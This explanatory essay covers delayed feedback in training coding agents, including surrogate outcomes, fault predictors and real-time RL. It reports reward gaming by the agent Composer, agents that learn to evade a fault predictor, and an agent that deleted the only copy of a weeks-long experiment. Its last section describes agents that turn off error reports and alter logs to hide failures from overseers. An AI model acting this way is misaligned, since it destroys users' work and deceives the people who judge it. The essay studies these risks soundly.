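Some trainers now reduce an agent's reward if its changes break something that worked before. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of checks that the agent's work satisfied, but it dropped to zero if any test that had passed before the change now failed. *WEAVE* (2026), which builds linked tasks from the histories of real projects, instead subtracts a penalty for such regressions.

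Suppose an agent's change satisfies nine of ten checks but breaks one older test. The all-or-nothing rule gives it no reward, but *WEAVE*'s rule may still give it a positive one if the trainers have set the penalty low. The agent could then gain reward by breaking old behaviour whenever that helps with the new task. The drawback of the all-or-nothing rule is that a good attempt with one small regression earns no more than a useless one. Such regressions may be uncommon, because before training, 84% of Kimi's failed runs on another benchmark, DeepSWE, kept every existing test passing.

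Both rewards broaden the check but don't lengthen the verification horizon, because they rely on tests that exist when the agent hands in its work. They would have caught the billing fault only if someone had already written a test of month-end invoicing with the cache in place.

Another approach is to predict the later failure. *Software World Models* (2026) trained a language model to forecast the consequences of a code change, including changes that pass their own tests but break other programs that depend on the code. The paper established the true consequences by running those programs. A good enough predictor could serve as a surrogate and let trainers penalise a change before the failure appears. This model is far from good enough. Its score for detecting hidden connections in real libraries was 0.142 out of 1, rising to 0.198 when it was also shown how other programs used the changed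 code.

Results on later tasks could also help decide which lessons an agent keeps. Some agents save notes, tools and procedures from past work and reuse them. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that passing a test shows that code works under certain conditions, not that the lesson behind it will improve later work. As a direction for future research, it proposes using later tasks to determine whether to keep, revise or undo each update. Rewarding agents for more distant results might also teach them to plan far ahead for how they will be judged, which is itself a danger.

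### Training on live users

Developers can also collect rewards from people using the agent for real work. Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, first did this with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Tab learned from whether users accepted its suggestions. Accepting one takes a moment, so this reward comes about as early as a reward can. The company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

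The company now uses a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They turn users' responses into rewards, update the model, test it and release it, all within about five hours. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. An edit that remains is better evidence than an accepted suggestion, but Jackson and colleagues don't say how long it had to remain, and a hidden fault also stays in the code until somebody notices it.

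Composer found two ways to exploit the reward. One was to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The trainers at first discarded any attempt with an invalid tool command, so the agent learned to censor its own failures, in the statistical sense, and avoid the penalty. Anyone who rewards later outcomes needs to guard against this, because many cases will still have no verdict when the training data are due, and an agent could learn to leave its worst work unjudged.

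The agent's other trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell sharply until the trainers noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real, because people who want to get something done will object. That is true of problems they can see. A user soon notices an agent that only asks questions, but the company with the billing cache would have been pleased with the agent's work for three weeks. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit. In the example at the start of this section, their responses would favour the hasty way of working, unless they noticed its faults before the tests revealed them.

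Cursor expects the wait for feedback to grow as agents do longer tasks in the background and users return every few hours to judge a finished result. Waiting much longer than that would conflict with its training method, which works best when the feedback is about the version currently being trained. With a new version every five hours, feedback that arrived after 30 days would be about a model 144 versions old.

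## Can a closer look now replace waiting?

A verdict that takes a month may arrive too late to train on, so it matters how much an evaluator can learn on the day the agent hands in its work. The evaluator can check the work more strictly, or use a surrogate that predicts the later outcome. Stricter checks find many problems that tests miss, but nobody has measured how many late failures they would prevent. Surrogates have shortened some waits from years to months, but somebody has to keep comparing their predictions with the later outcomes, especially once agents train on the surrogates.

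### What reviewers find in code that passes

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tried a stricter check in August 2025. It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed all of the developers' tests, which it hadn't seen, in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

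All four passing pull requests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request mergeable, about a third of the time the original tasks took. These results come from only four pull requests, and the people judging them didn't maintain the projects.

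In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Because reviewers can be inconsistent, they also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The published averages imply that they accepted about 37% of the AI patches, a little over half the rate for the human-written ones. METR therefore concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of AI patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency.

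The maintainers rejected patches that didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or fell short of the project's standards. A patch that breaks other code would probably have caused a failure after the merge, so a reviewer who rejects it catches the problem without the wait. But untidy code may never fail, and in the CodeThread experiment standard quality measures did not predict which later tasks would go wrong.

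Neither study followed the patches any further. To find out how much waiting a review replaces, researchers would have to merge a random sample of patches regardless of the reviews, then count the later failures among those the reviewers had approved and those they had rejected. The agents also had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The newest model in the larger study dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better.

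The 68% also suggests that reviewers can be too strict. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, if a company's reviewers sent back 32% of the 900 sound ones, they would return 288 sound changes along with at most 100 faulty ones. Some of the objections must have been minor, since the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average. Tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution.

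### What a surrogate has to capture

According to DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, a surrogate must not only predict the later outcome but also capture every effect that the treatment has on it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use a precise version of this condition from a 1989 paper by Prentice. It requires that the outcome not depend on the treatment among cases with the same surrogate value and background.

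For two coding agents, this means that changes with the same early score must fail equally often, whichever agent wrote them. If changes that score 8 fail 5% of the time for one agent and 15% for the other, the score doesn't capture something about the second agent's work.

One measurement rarely captures everything, so Athey and colleagues combine several. Let *S* be the early measurements, *X* the background facts known beforehand and *Y* the later outcome. The surrogate index is the average later outcome among past cases with the same *S* and *X*:

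index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The estimated long-term effect of a treatment is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group.

Suppose a company finds in its records that each crash report in a change's first week goes with a 20-point higher chance of a serious failure within six months, and each security warning with a 5-point higher chance. The company then assigns tasks at random to its old agent and a new one. The new agent's changes average 0.1 fewer crash reports but 0.2 more security warnings each. The index predicts that using the new agent will change the chance of a serious failure by (−0.1 × 20) + (0.2 × 5) = −1 point, or one fewer serious failure per hundred changes.

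The method rests on three assumptions:

- unconfoundedness: apart from the treatment, the two groups differ only by chance or in ways the data record, which random assignment ensures
- surrogacy: the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measurements
- comparability: the early measurements predict the later outcome in the new cases just as they did in the old ones.

The company can't test surrogacy with these data, because the old records don't show what the new agent would have done and the new records don't yet include the outcome.

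Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme at four sites in California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. They hid the later outcomes at one site, Riverside. At the other three, they hid who had received the training and used the records only to learn how early results predict later ones. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to estimate the nine-year effect on employment at Riverside. The estimate was close to the one from the full nine years of data, and its standard error was 35% smaller because the index leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the early results.

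Someone had to wait the full nine years before the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough. They propose a "library" of indices that have matched long-term outcomes in several studies, so that future programmes of the same kind can rely on them. Nobody seems to have built such a library for agents' work.

Combining several early measurements can work better than relying on one. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of deciding which customers to target. From the first month on, estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue from an index of early measurements were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

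### When the early measure improves and the outcome worsens

*Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (Lauer, 2018) describes how, in the 1980s, irregular heartbeats looked to heart doctors like a sound surrogate for the risk of sudden death. A large body of research had found that heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppressed the extra beats seemed likely to save lives.

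The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried up to three drugs on each of 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them, one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. The trial randomly assigned only these patients to that drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already passed the early check. Over an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo. The trial stopped using both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

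The drugs improved what the surrogate measured, but they also caused dangerous heart rhythms that it didn't capture. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that data on more than 3,000 earlier patients had shown no sign of this danger. Without a placebo group, it is hard to tell whether a patient died from the drug or from the heart disease. A company that reviews an agent's failures without a comparison group has the same difficulty.

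A surrogate can also fail because people work towards it. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. All sections of a course have the same syllabus and exam, and students must take the follow-on courses whether or not they liked the first one. The researchers could therefore measure each professor's effect on grades in both the introductory course and later courses.

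Professors whose students did better in the introductory course tended to harm those students' results in more advanced courses. Less experienced instructors without doctorates got better results at first and worse results later. Students also tended to give higher ratings to professors whose students got better early grades, and lower ratings to those whose students did better in later courses. The introductory calculus professor who ranked last for later learning ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for early grades.

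Carrell and West point out that professors see the exam in advance, so they can spend time on material that raises scores but has little lasting value. An agent that has learned what tests usually cover is in much the same position, and its next task on the same code corresponds to the follow-on course.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another cause of failure, an unrecorded factor that may affect both the early measurement and the outcome. For example, careful teams may write more tests and also have fewer late failures, mainly because they are careful. An index based on their records would overstate the effect of the tests, so an agent that wrote many tests without the same care would get too high a score.

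These cases are unusual, which is partly why people remember them. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms that run thousands of experiments a year. They agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run, and that the published literature probably overstates how often this happens. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

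The reversals that do occur often involve quality. Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Hidden faults in code are also a quality problem that users don't notice at first, so agents' work may resemble these exceptions more than the typical website experiment.

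The platforms also found that few measures predict a long-term outcome better than an early measurement of the outcome itself, though this is often rather than always true. The equivalent for code would be to use fixes in the first week to predict fixes over six months. This is a reasonable start, because many of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri's team found came in the first week. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that this approach can work poorly for infrequent events such as travel bookings, and serious failures are infrequent too. The dormant bugs in the Apache systems also had different causes from those that surfaced promptly, so an agent could introduce fewer early bugs without introducing fewer late ones.

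### Can anyone spot the faulty changes at merge?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether agents' merges that later needed a fix had looked different, when they were merged, from those that didn't. They compared the length of the review, the number of commits, the amount of rewriting after the first submission and the number of review comments. Across all projects, the two groups were nearly identical, though the merges that later needed a fix had slightly shorter reviews and fewer comments.

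Within a single project, merges with more commits did need fixes more often. The odds of needing a fix rose 6.1 times with each tenfold increase in the commit count plus one, such as from 1 commit to 19. If 4.5% of one-commit merges need a fix, about 22% of 19-commit merges would. But typical agent pull requests have between one and four commits. Going from three commits to seven raises the odds only about 1.7 times. If 4.5% of three-commit merges need a fix, about 7.5% of seven-commit merges would, so more than nine in ten of those would still need no fix.

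Within a project, merges with more review comments were more likely to need a fix, perhaps because difficult changes attract more discussion. Across projects, the relationship reversed, perhaps because projects that review thoroughly have fewer faults. A company that built its predictor on data from many projects could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its own.

Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which of the files changed by agents' pull requests would later be modified again. They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen file that was later modified than to a randomly chosen file that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

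A model that used the text of the code to predict whether a file would later change had an AUC of 0.70. A simpler model, which used only the file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months, reached 0.78. Neither score is strong evidence about failures, because people modified about 80% of the files, often for reasons unrelated to faults. The text-based model was also poor at identifying which lines would change. Of the tenth of each file's lines that it ranked highest, 36.7% later changed, compared with 39.7% of the longest lines. Predictions of when a file would change were only slightly better than guesses.

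A file's recent history can help in deciding where to look, but it is a poor measure of the quality of an agent's work. The file was already changing often before the agent touched it, so careful and careless agents working on the same file would get nearly the same score.

Qu reports far better results for VulnBERT, a model that predicts whether a kernel commit introduces a vulnerability. It combines a language model with 51 hand-written features, such as whether the code takes a lock without releasing it. After training on data up to 2023, it flagged 92.2% of the faulty commits in a 2024 test set (its recall) and 1.2% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Its AUC was 0.984.

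How useful a flag is also depends on how many changes are faulty. Suppose VulnBERT did equally well on the 1,000 changes in the earlier example, of which 100 are faulty. It would flag 92 of the faulty changes and 11 of the 900 sound ones, so about 90% of its flags would be right. With fewer faulty changes, that share drops:

| Share of changes that are faulty | Correct flags, VulnBERT | Correct flags, simpler model |
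|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.7% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 17% |
| 4.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% | 2% |

The simpler model, CodeBERT, is a language model for code that Qu trained for the same purpose. It caught almost as many faults (89.2%) but also flagged 48.1% of the safe commits, so it is nearly useless when faults are rare. Qu reports that 98.7% of VulnBERT's flags are right. That figure matches the first row of the table, so about half of the commits in the test set must have been faulty, a far higher share than a company should expect in ordinary work.

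Even so, a predictor this good would be better than a long wait. Of the 897 changes it didn't flag, 8 would be faulty, so 99.1% would be sound. In the earlier example, waiting 90 days gave a figure of 98.6% and wrongly blamed about 16 sound changes, while the predictor would wrongly blame 11.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result would hold for agents' code. If the test commits date from 2024, they were about two years old at most when Qu collected the data, so any whose faults took longer to appear would have been counted as safe. Qu also reports that the model tends to miss logic errors and faults that span several files. The billing cache fault was both, since the code looked normal and failed only because of how a separate month-end job worked. And Qu tested the model only on the kernel, where many faults follow familiar patterns, such as failing to release memory.

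### What happens when agents train on the predictor

A predictor learns from faults that developers or agents produced without trying to avoid its flags. Once trainers reward an agent for avoiding those flags, the agent can earn the reward either by writing sounder code or by writing faults that the predictor doesn't detect.

Suppose VulnBERT's rates hold at the start, so that it flags 92 of the 100 faulty changes in every 1,000 and misses 8. After the agent is trained, VulnBERT flags only 12 faulty changes. In the good case, the agent has stopped making the other 80 mistakes, and 8 faults remain hidden. In the bad case, it has stopped making only 50 of them and now makes the other 30 in a form that VulnBERT misses, perhaps by taking a lock in one function and not releasing it in another, so 38 faults remain hidden. The company would see about the same number of flags in both cases.

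The predictor's recall falls from 92% to 60% in the good case and to 24% in the bad one, so a fall in recall doesn't prove that the agent is exploiting the predictor. How many unflagged changes fail later is a more useful measure.

Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform company that might find that people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then send everybody a notification every 7 days. Day-7 activity rises, but it no longer has the same relationship to day-60 activity. In surrogate index terms, the company has broken comparability, because its new users are active on day 7 for a different reason. The number of commits would be even easier to manipulate, since an agent can combine its commits before handing in the work.

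In the platforms' experience, surrogates tend to work only for experiments of the same kind, and they go out of date as those experiments change. This doesn't suggest a fixed interval for checking a surrogate, but an agent's trainers would need to check it again whenever they change the reward, replace the underlying model or give the agent a new kind of task. While the agent is training on the surrogate, they should probably check it continuously. In the experiments with faulty checkers, some models needed accurate verdicts much more often than others.

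A check can cover just a sample of the work. In the example above, a company that followed 200 unflagged changes long enough for any faults to show would expect about two failures in the good case and eight in the bad one, which is usually enough to tell the two cases apart. It would need to follow about 1,100 changes to have an 80% chance of noticing a smaller shift, such as a doubling of the good case's rate of missed faults.

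The sample should include some flagged changes too. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms end obviously bad experiments early, so they have little evidence on whether their surrogates predict harm correctly. Similarly, a company that never merges a flagged change never learns which flags were wrong. It could pick a few flagged changes at random and have an expert investigate them, or release them where a failure would do little harm and be easy to undo.

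These checks still take as long as the faults do to appear. In the meantime, the company could use a second predictor only to evaluate the agent, not to train it. If the flags the agent trains on become rarer while the second predictor's don't, the agent has probably learned to avoid the flags rather than the faults. Carrell and West cite a similar proposal to write entirely new questions for every school exam so that teachers can't coach students on the old ones. But two predictors built from the same records probably miss many of the same faults, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than a low count of late failures.

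## What does slow feedback cost?

Suppose a company merges 200 of an agent's changes a day and judges each one after 30 days. By the time it judges the first changes, it has merged 6,000. In Takerngsaksiri's study, 4.5% of agents' merges needed a fix within a month. At that rate, about 270 of the 6,000 changes are faulty. With a one-week wait, the company would have merged 1,400 changes, about 63 of them faulty.

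The company would have merged some of the 270 faulty changes even with immediate verdicts. If it could have switched at once to an agent that makes half as many mistakes, an immediate verdict would have prevented 135 of them. Early verdicts would mainly help it repair the faults sooner if no better agent exists.

The company would also notice serious trouble well before day 30. Half of the fixes in that study came within the first week. If those fixes arrive at an even pace, about 16 of the first 1,400 changes will have needed a fix by day 7. An agent with twice the fault rate would have about 32, easily enough to notice. The company would be exposed for the full month mainly to faults that appear slowly and to small differences between agents.

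Exposure matters most when nobody can undo the damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The run still counted as solved, so an agent like this could repeat the mistake until somebody traced the loss back to it.

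### More possible causes

If something breaks on day 30, any of the 6,000 changes merged by then could be the cause. If developers can reproduce the fault, they can search for the cause with Git's bisect command, which tests the midpoint of the history, then the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on until it finds the change where the failure first appears. Searching 200 changes takes about 8 tests, and searching 6,000 takes about 13.

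But the search finds the change that triggered the failure, which may not be the one at fault. For the joystick driver, it would have pointed to the file system commit that made the old mistake harmful.

Many late outcomes can't be reproduced. If sales fall a month after an agent redesigns a checkout page, the cause could be the page, a price rise or a competitor's discount. The company can isolate the page's effect by showing the new page to a random half of its customers, but the longer it waits, the more customers it needs. If each day adds the same amount of unrelated variation and the page's effect stays the same size, a comparison after 30 days needs 30 times as many customers to be as precise as one after a single day.

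### Verdicts on a model that has been replaced

By the time a verdict arrives, the company using the agent may have switched models. Claude Opus 4.6 was available by 3 March 2026, when METR corrected its score for that model. By 21 November, Snorkel AI's leaderboard included Opus 5.5, after releases of Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 over roughly the same period, with two versions in between. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore each released a new version about every three months.

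Agents' abilities also change. METR tracks this with the "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. It is unrelated to how long anyone waits for a verdict. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) puts METR's figure at 129 days as of October.

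The table assumes that a new model comes out every 90 days, that the company switches immediately, and that time horizons double every 130 days:

| Wait | Chance that the model has been replaced | Growth in time horizon during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 8% | 1.04 times |
| 30 days | 33% | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 100% | 1.6 times |
| 180 days | 100%, twice over | 2.6 times |
| A year | 100%, four times over | 7 times |

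An old verdict still has some uses. A faulty change needs fixing whichever model wrote it, and a new model may share its predecessor's weaknesses. On SlopCodeBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.5. Knowing what kinds of mistakes an agent makes will probably stay useful to a company for longer than knowing how often it fails.

### One reward for a long run

An agent fixing a bug may take 30 steps and receive one reward at the end. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a good result makes every step in the run more likely next time, and a bad result makes every step less likely. If only step 4 was a mistake, training still penalises the other 29. This evens out over many runs, because good steps occur more often in successful runs, but training needs more runs than it would with feedback on each step.

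*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) measured this cost in a toy task. At each step, a model saw a random handwritten digit and earned a reward for naming it correctly. The researchers then made each answer's reward depend partly on later answers, which had nothing to do with it. When this mixing extends over a horizon of *h* steps, the variance (noise) in each training update is roughly

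Σ + Π·(*h* + 1/*h* − 2)

Here Σ is the noise from the task itself, and the second term is the noise from crediting the wrong answers, which is zero at *h* = 1. Once *h* is large, doubling it nearly doubles the noise, so the model needs nearly twice as much data. In the experiment, the number of answers the model needed to reach 99% accuracy did rise nearly linearly with *h*, except at very short horizons.

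The cost could also grow much faster. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models a process in which each step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so that only a fraction η (eta) of the signal survives. After *k* steps, the remaining signal is η^*k*. With *n* runs and an initial signal strength of Δ², the final outcomes can reveal only the quality of steps within about this distance of the end:

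ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/η)

In Emadi's example of a semiconductor factory, with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers, the distance is 47 steps. With 1,000 wafers it would be 33, so ten times as much data adds only 14 steps. Repeating a run from the same starting point doesn't help much either, because the repeats tend to succeed or fail together. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, even thousands of repeats give no more information than five independent runs. Checking the work partway through does help, because the signal then has to last only until the next check.

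Emadi's model doesn't fit every late failure. The billing cache would produce wrong invoices no matter how many unrelated changes came after it, so its signal wouldn't fade. The model fits diffuse harm better, such as the harm from a slightly overcomplicated design that later developers partly tidy up.

At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues proved in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) that the data needed can grow with only the logarithm of the horizon. Their proof requires the total reward to stay on a fixed scale, and it covers only problems small enough to list every situation and action in a table. A coding agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so its trainers can't rely much on this result. It does show that a long horizon doesn't by itself make learning hard.

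Trainers can reduce the noise by discounting, which means giving later rewards less weight, but this can favour a quick method over a better one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one method that always succeeds, in three or four steps, and another that takes two steps but sometimes fails. Suppose the quick method succeeds 90% of the time and the reliable one is equally likely to take three steps or four. If each step after the first cuts the reward by 10%, the quick method scores 0.81 and the reliable one 0.77. If each cuts it by only 1%, the quick method scores 0.89 and the reliable one 0.98.

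They can also reward individual steps, if somebody can tell which ones were wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs, then tested whether six leading models could find it. The best model found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of runs in which the agent operated a computer. A small model trained on the human labels did better. When the researchers used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate on SWE-bench rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. But the labellers judged each step only on what the agent could have known at the time, so this feedback can't replace evidence that appears later.

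### Effective horizon length

The idea that slow feedback makes training more expensive was central to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a well-known forecast of AI progress. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which Cotra took to mean a model that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. The forecast used the "effective horizon length", which is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* illustrates the range with balancing a pole on your hand, which gives feedback in under a second, and running a company, which gives it after months or years.

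Cotra estimated the computation needed for training as

*F* × *H* × *K*·*P*^α

where *F* is the number of calculations for each second of the model's experience, *H* is the effective horizon length in seconds, and *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. The last part, *K*·*P*^α, is how many horizons' worth of data a model of that size needs. Doubling *H* therefore doubles the cost.

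In one example, Cotra put the cost of training a model with about 3 billion parameters to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does at about $200 million in 2020, assuming a horizon of one hour. The same formula gives $144 billion for a horizon of 30 days, which is 720 times as long. For transformative AI, the median estimate rose from about 10³¹ calculations with horizons of around half a minute to about 10³⁸ with horizons of around a year.

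Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and gave several reasons why it might be shorter than it seemed. Skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. People could reward behaviour that they expect to lead to good results later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. And the agent might not have to keep running until the consequences of its work are known. This last reason applies to code, because waiting 30 days to see whether a change holds up uses almost no computing power. The $144 billion would apply only if the model had to be active for the whole month.

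### Short training, longer tasks

In 2025, AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* guessed that about 90% of AI training was predicting the next piece of text and 9% was simple coding problems and short essays. Developers used these tasks because they were quick and easy to grade. Even so, models have become much better at long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, could do tasks that take a person 15 minutes with 80% reliability. According to Metavert, METR judged by October 2026 that some models could probably do tasks of 3 to 4 hours with the same reliability, and tasks of 16 hours or more half the time.

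This suggests that agents can learn to do long tasks without training on many tasks of that length. But developers have also been training agents on longer tasks, and METR thought this might explain why progress had sped up since 2024. Nobody outside the developers can say how much of the improvement came from training on short tasks alone.

The scores for long tasks are a little too high, because METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate. METR (2026) adds that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a long time horizon doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task.

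The result of a long task can be available immediately. METR can score a 16-hour task as soon as the agent finishes it. Agents' progress on such tasks is good evidence that they can keep working towards a goal, but it doesn't show that they have learned to avoid faults that surface a month later.

Cotra's forecast put transformative AI around the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Using only the middle range of horizons, from hours to days, would have barely changed the forecast. The error therefore doesn't refute the idea that longer horizons make training more expensive.

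### What fast checking makes easy

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) makes the more general claim that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can be checked at once
- the result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution
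- the check shows how good a solution is, not only whether it passes.

Wei expects AI to become much better at tasks with these properties than at others, so work whose results come late would improve more slowly. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. If Wei is right, coding agents should get better at passing tests faster than they get better at writing code that lasts.

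There is little evidence for the claim about speed. Wei points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade were quick to check and that AI has solved most of them. But slow benchmarks rarely become popular, as Wei also notes, so there are few to compare them with. Kadam found that more capable models also write more secure and maintainable code, which suggests that skills learned from quick checks carry over to some other qualities. But those qualities were also measured when the code was handed in, so the finding doesn't show how well the code lasts.

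People can sometimes make a task quicker to check by preparing in advance, for instance by writing thorough tests. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), says that an AI can practise a task well only if it can start again from the same point. A company can't repeat a month of business with a different agent the way it can rerun a test thousands of times.

### Waits can overlap

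Wei's properties include quick checks and many checks at once, and a task can have the second without the first. The company with 200 merges a day and a 30-day wait gets no verdicts in the first month, then 200 a day. Over the first year it receives 67,000 verdicts, only 8% fewer than the 73,000 it would have received without the wait.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what such delays cost in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the result of the option it chose. They measured the cost as regret, the expected reward that the learner loses compared with always choosing the best option. If each option's results follow a fixed pattern of chance, the regret after *n* choices satisfies

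E[*R*ₙ] ≤ E[*R*ₙ without delay] + Σᵢ Δᵢ·E[*G*ᵢ]

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is on average than the best option, and *G*ᵢ is the largest number of results from option *i* that the learner is waiting for at any one time.

Suppose the company is choosing between two agents, one with a fault rate of 4.5% and the other with 9%, and is never waiting for more than 6,000 verdicts. The delay then causes at most (0.09 − 0.045) × 6,000 = 270 extra faulty changes. This limit is the same whether the company uses the agents for one year or ten, because each verdict on an agent is as informative as any other and the company can use them in whatever order they arrive.

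Delay can increase regret much more if the options can change in any way over time. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the learner, each of which makes one choice and then waits for the result. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices, a delay of 6,000 choices can make it about 77 times as large. Joulani and colleagues did not prove that regret has to be this high when the learner sees only the results of its own choices.

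Real agents fall somewhere in between, since each version is fairly stable but a new one arrives every few months. The company may therefore merge a batch of extra faulty changes with each release, rather than just once. At 200 merges a day and 90 days per model, that is up to 270 in every 18,000 changes, or 1.5%.

Waits also can't overlap when each correction depends on the results of the one before. If trainers check how each corrected version's work holds up before correcting the agent again, a 30-day wait allows about 12 rounds a year, compared with about 1,750 for Cursor's five-hour cycle.

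## Can rewarding later outcomes create new dangers?

Most of the late failures described so far were accidents, which training on later verdicts could help prevent. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), worries about a more capable agent that can predict how people will check its work. Rewarding that agent for later outcomes might teach it either to avoid failures or to hide them for longer.

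### From an hour to a year

Christiano made this argument in reply to Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. It begins with a company that wants an AI system to write good code. To give process-based feedback, the company would read the code and ask the system to explain its decisions. To give outcome-based feedback, it would run the code, measure the computing power it uses and see what users report in the first hour. Christiano expects many companies to choose outcome-based feedback, because running an engineer's code tells you a lot about it, especially if the engineer knows more than you do.

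Outcome-based feedback rewards anything that makes the first hour look good, which includes sound code but also code that edits the logs or deletes users' complaints. The company will discover some of this tampering later, perhaps because customers stop coming back. It can then label those cases as bad and train the system on them.

After this training, the system may have stopped tampering, or it may have stopped only the kinds of tampering that people catch later. In the second case, the company wanted only some code but now has a system that plans months ahead to look good. Each further round of corrections removes the failures that people can still find, until only those that nobody can find or undo are left.

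Suppose an agent can respond to a difficult fault in three ways, and the company rates these shares of its attempts as successful (the numbers are invented):

| What the agent does | Judged after an hour | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to fix the fault | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Turns off the error reports | 95% | 40% | 10% |
| Turns off the reports and alters the logs | 93% | 85% | 45% |

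If the agent is trained on results from the first hour, turning off the error reports scores best. Extending the window to 30 days makes that a bad choice, but the more thorough cover-up now scores best. A year is long enough for the honest attempt to score best. Longer windows work in this example because even the best cover-up is eventually discovered. Christiano fears that a sufficiently capable agent would find one that stays hidden for longer than any window the company can use.

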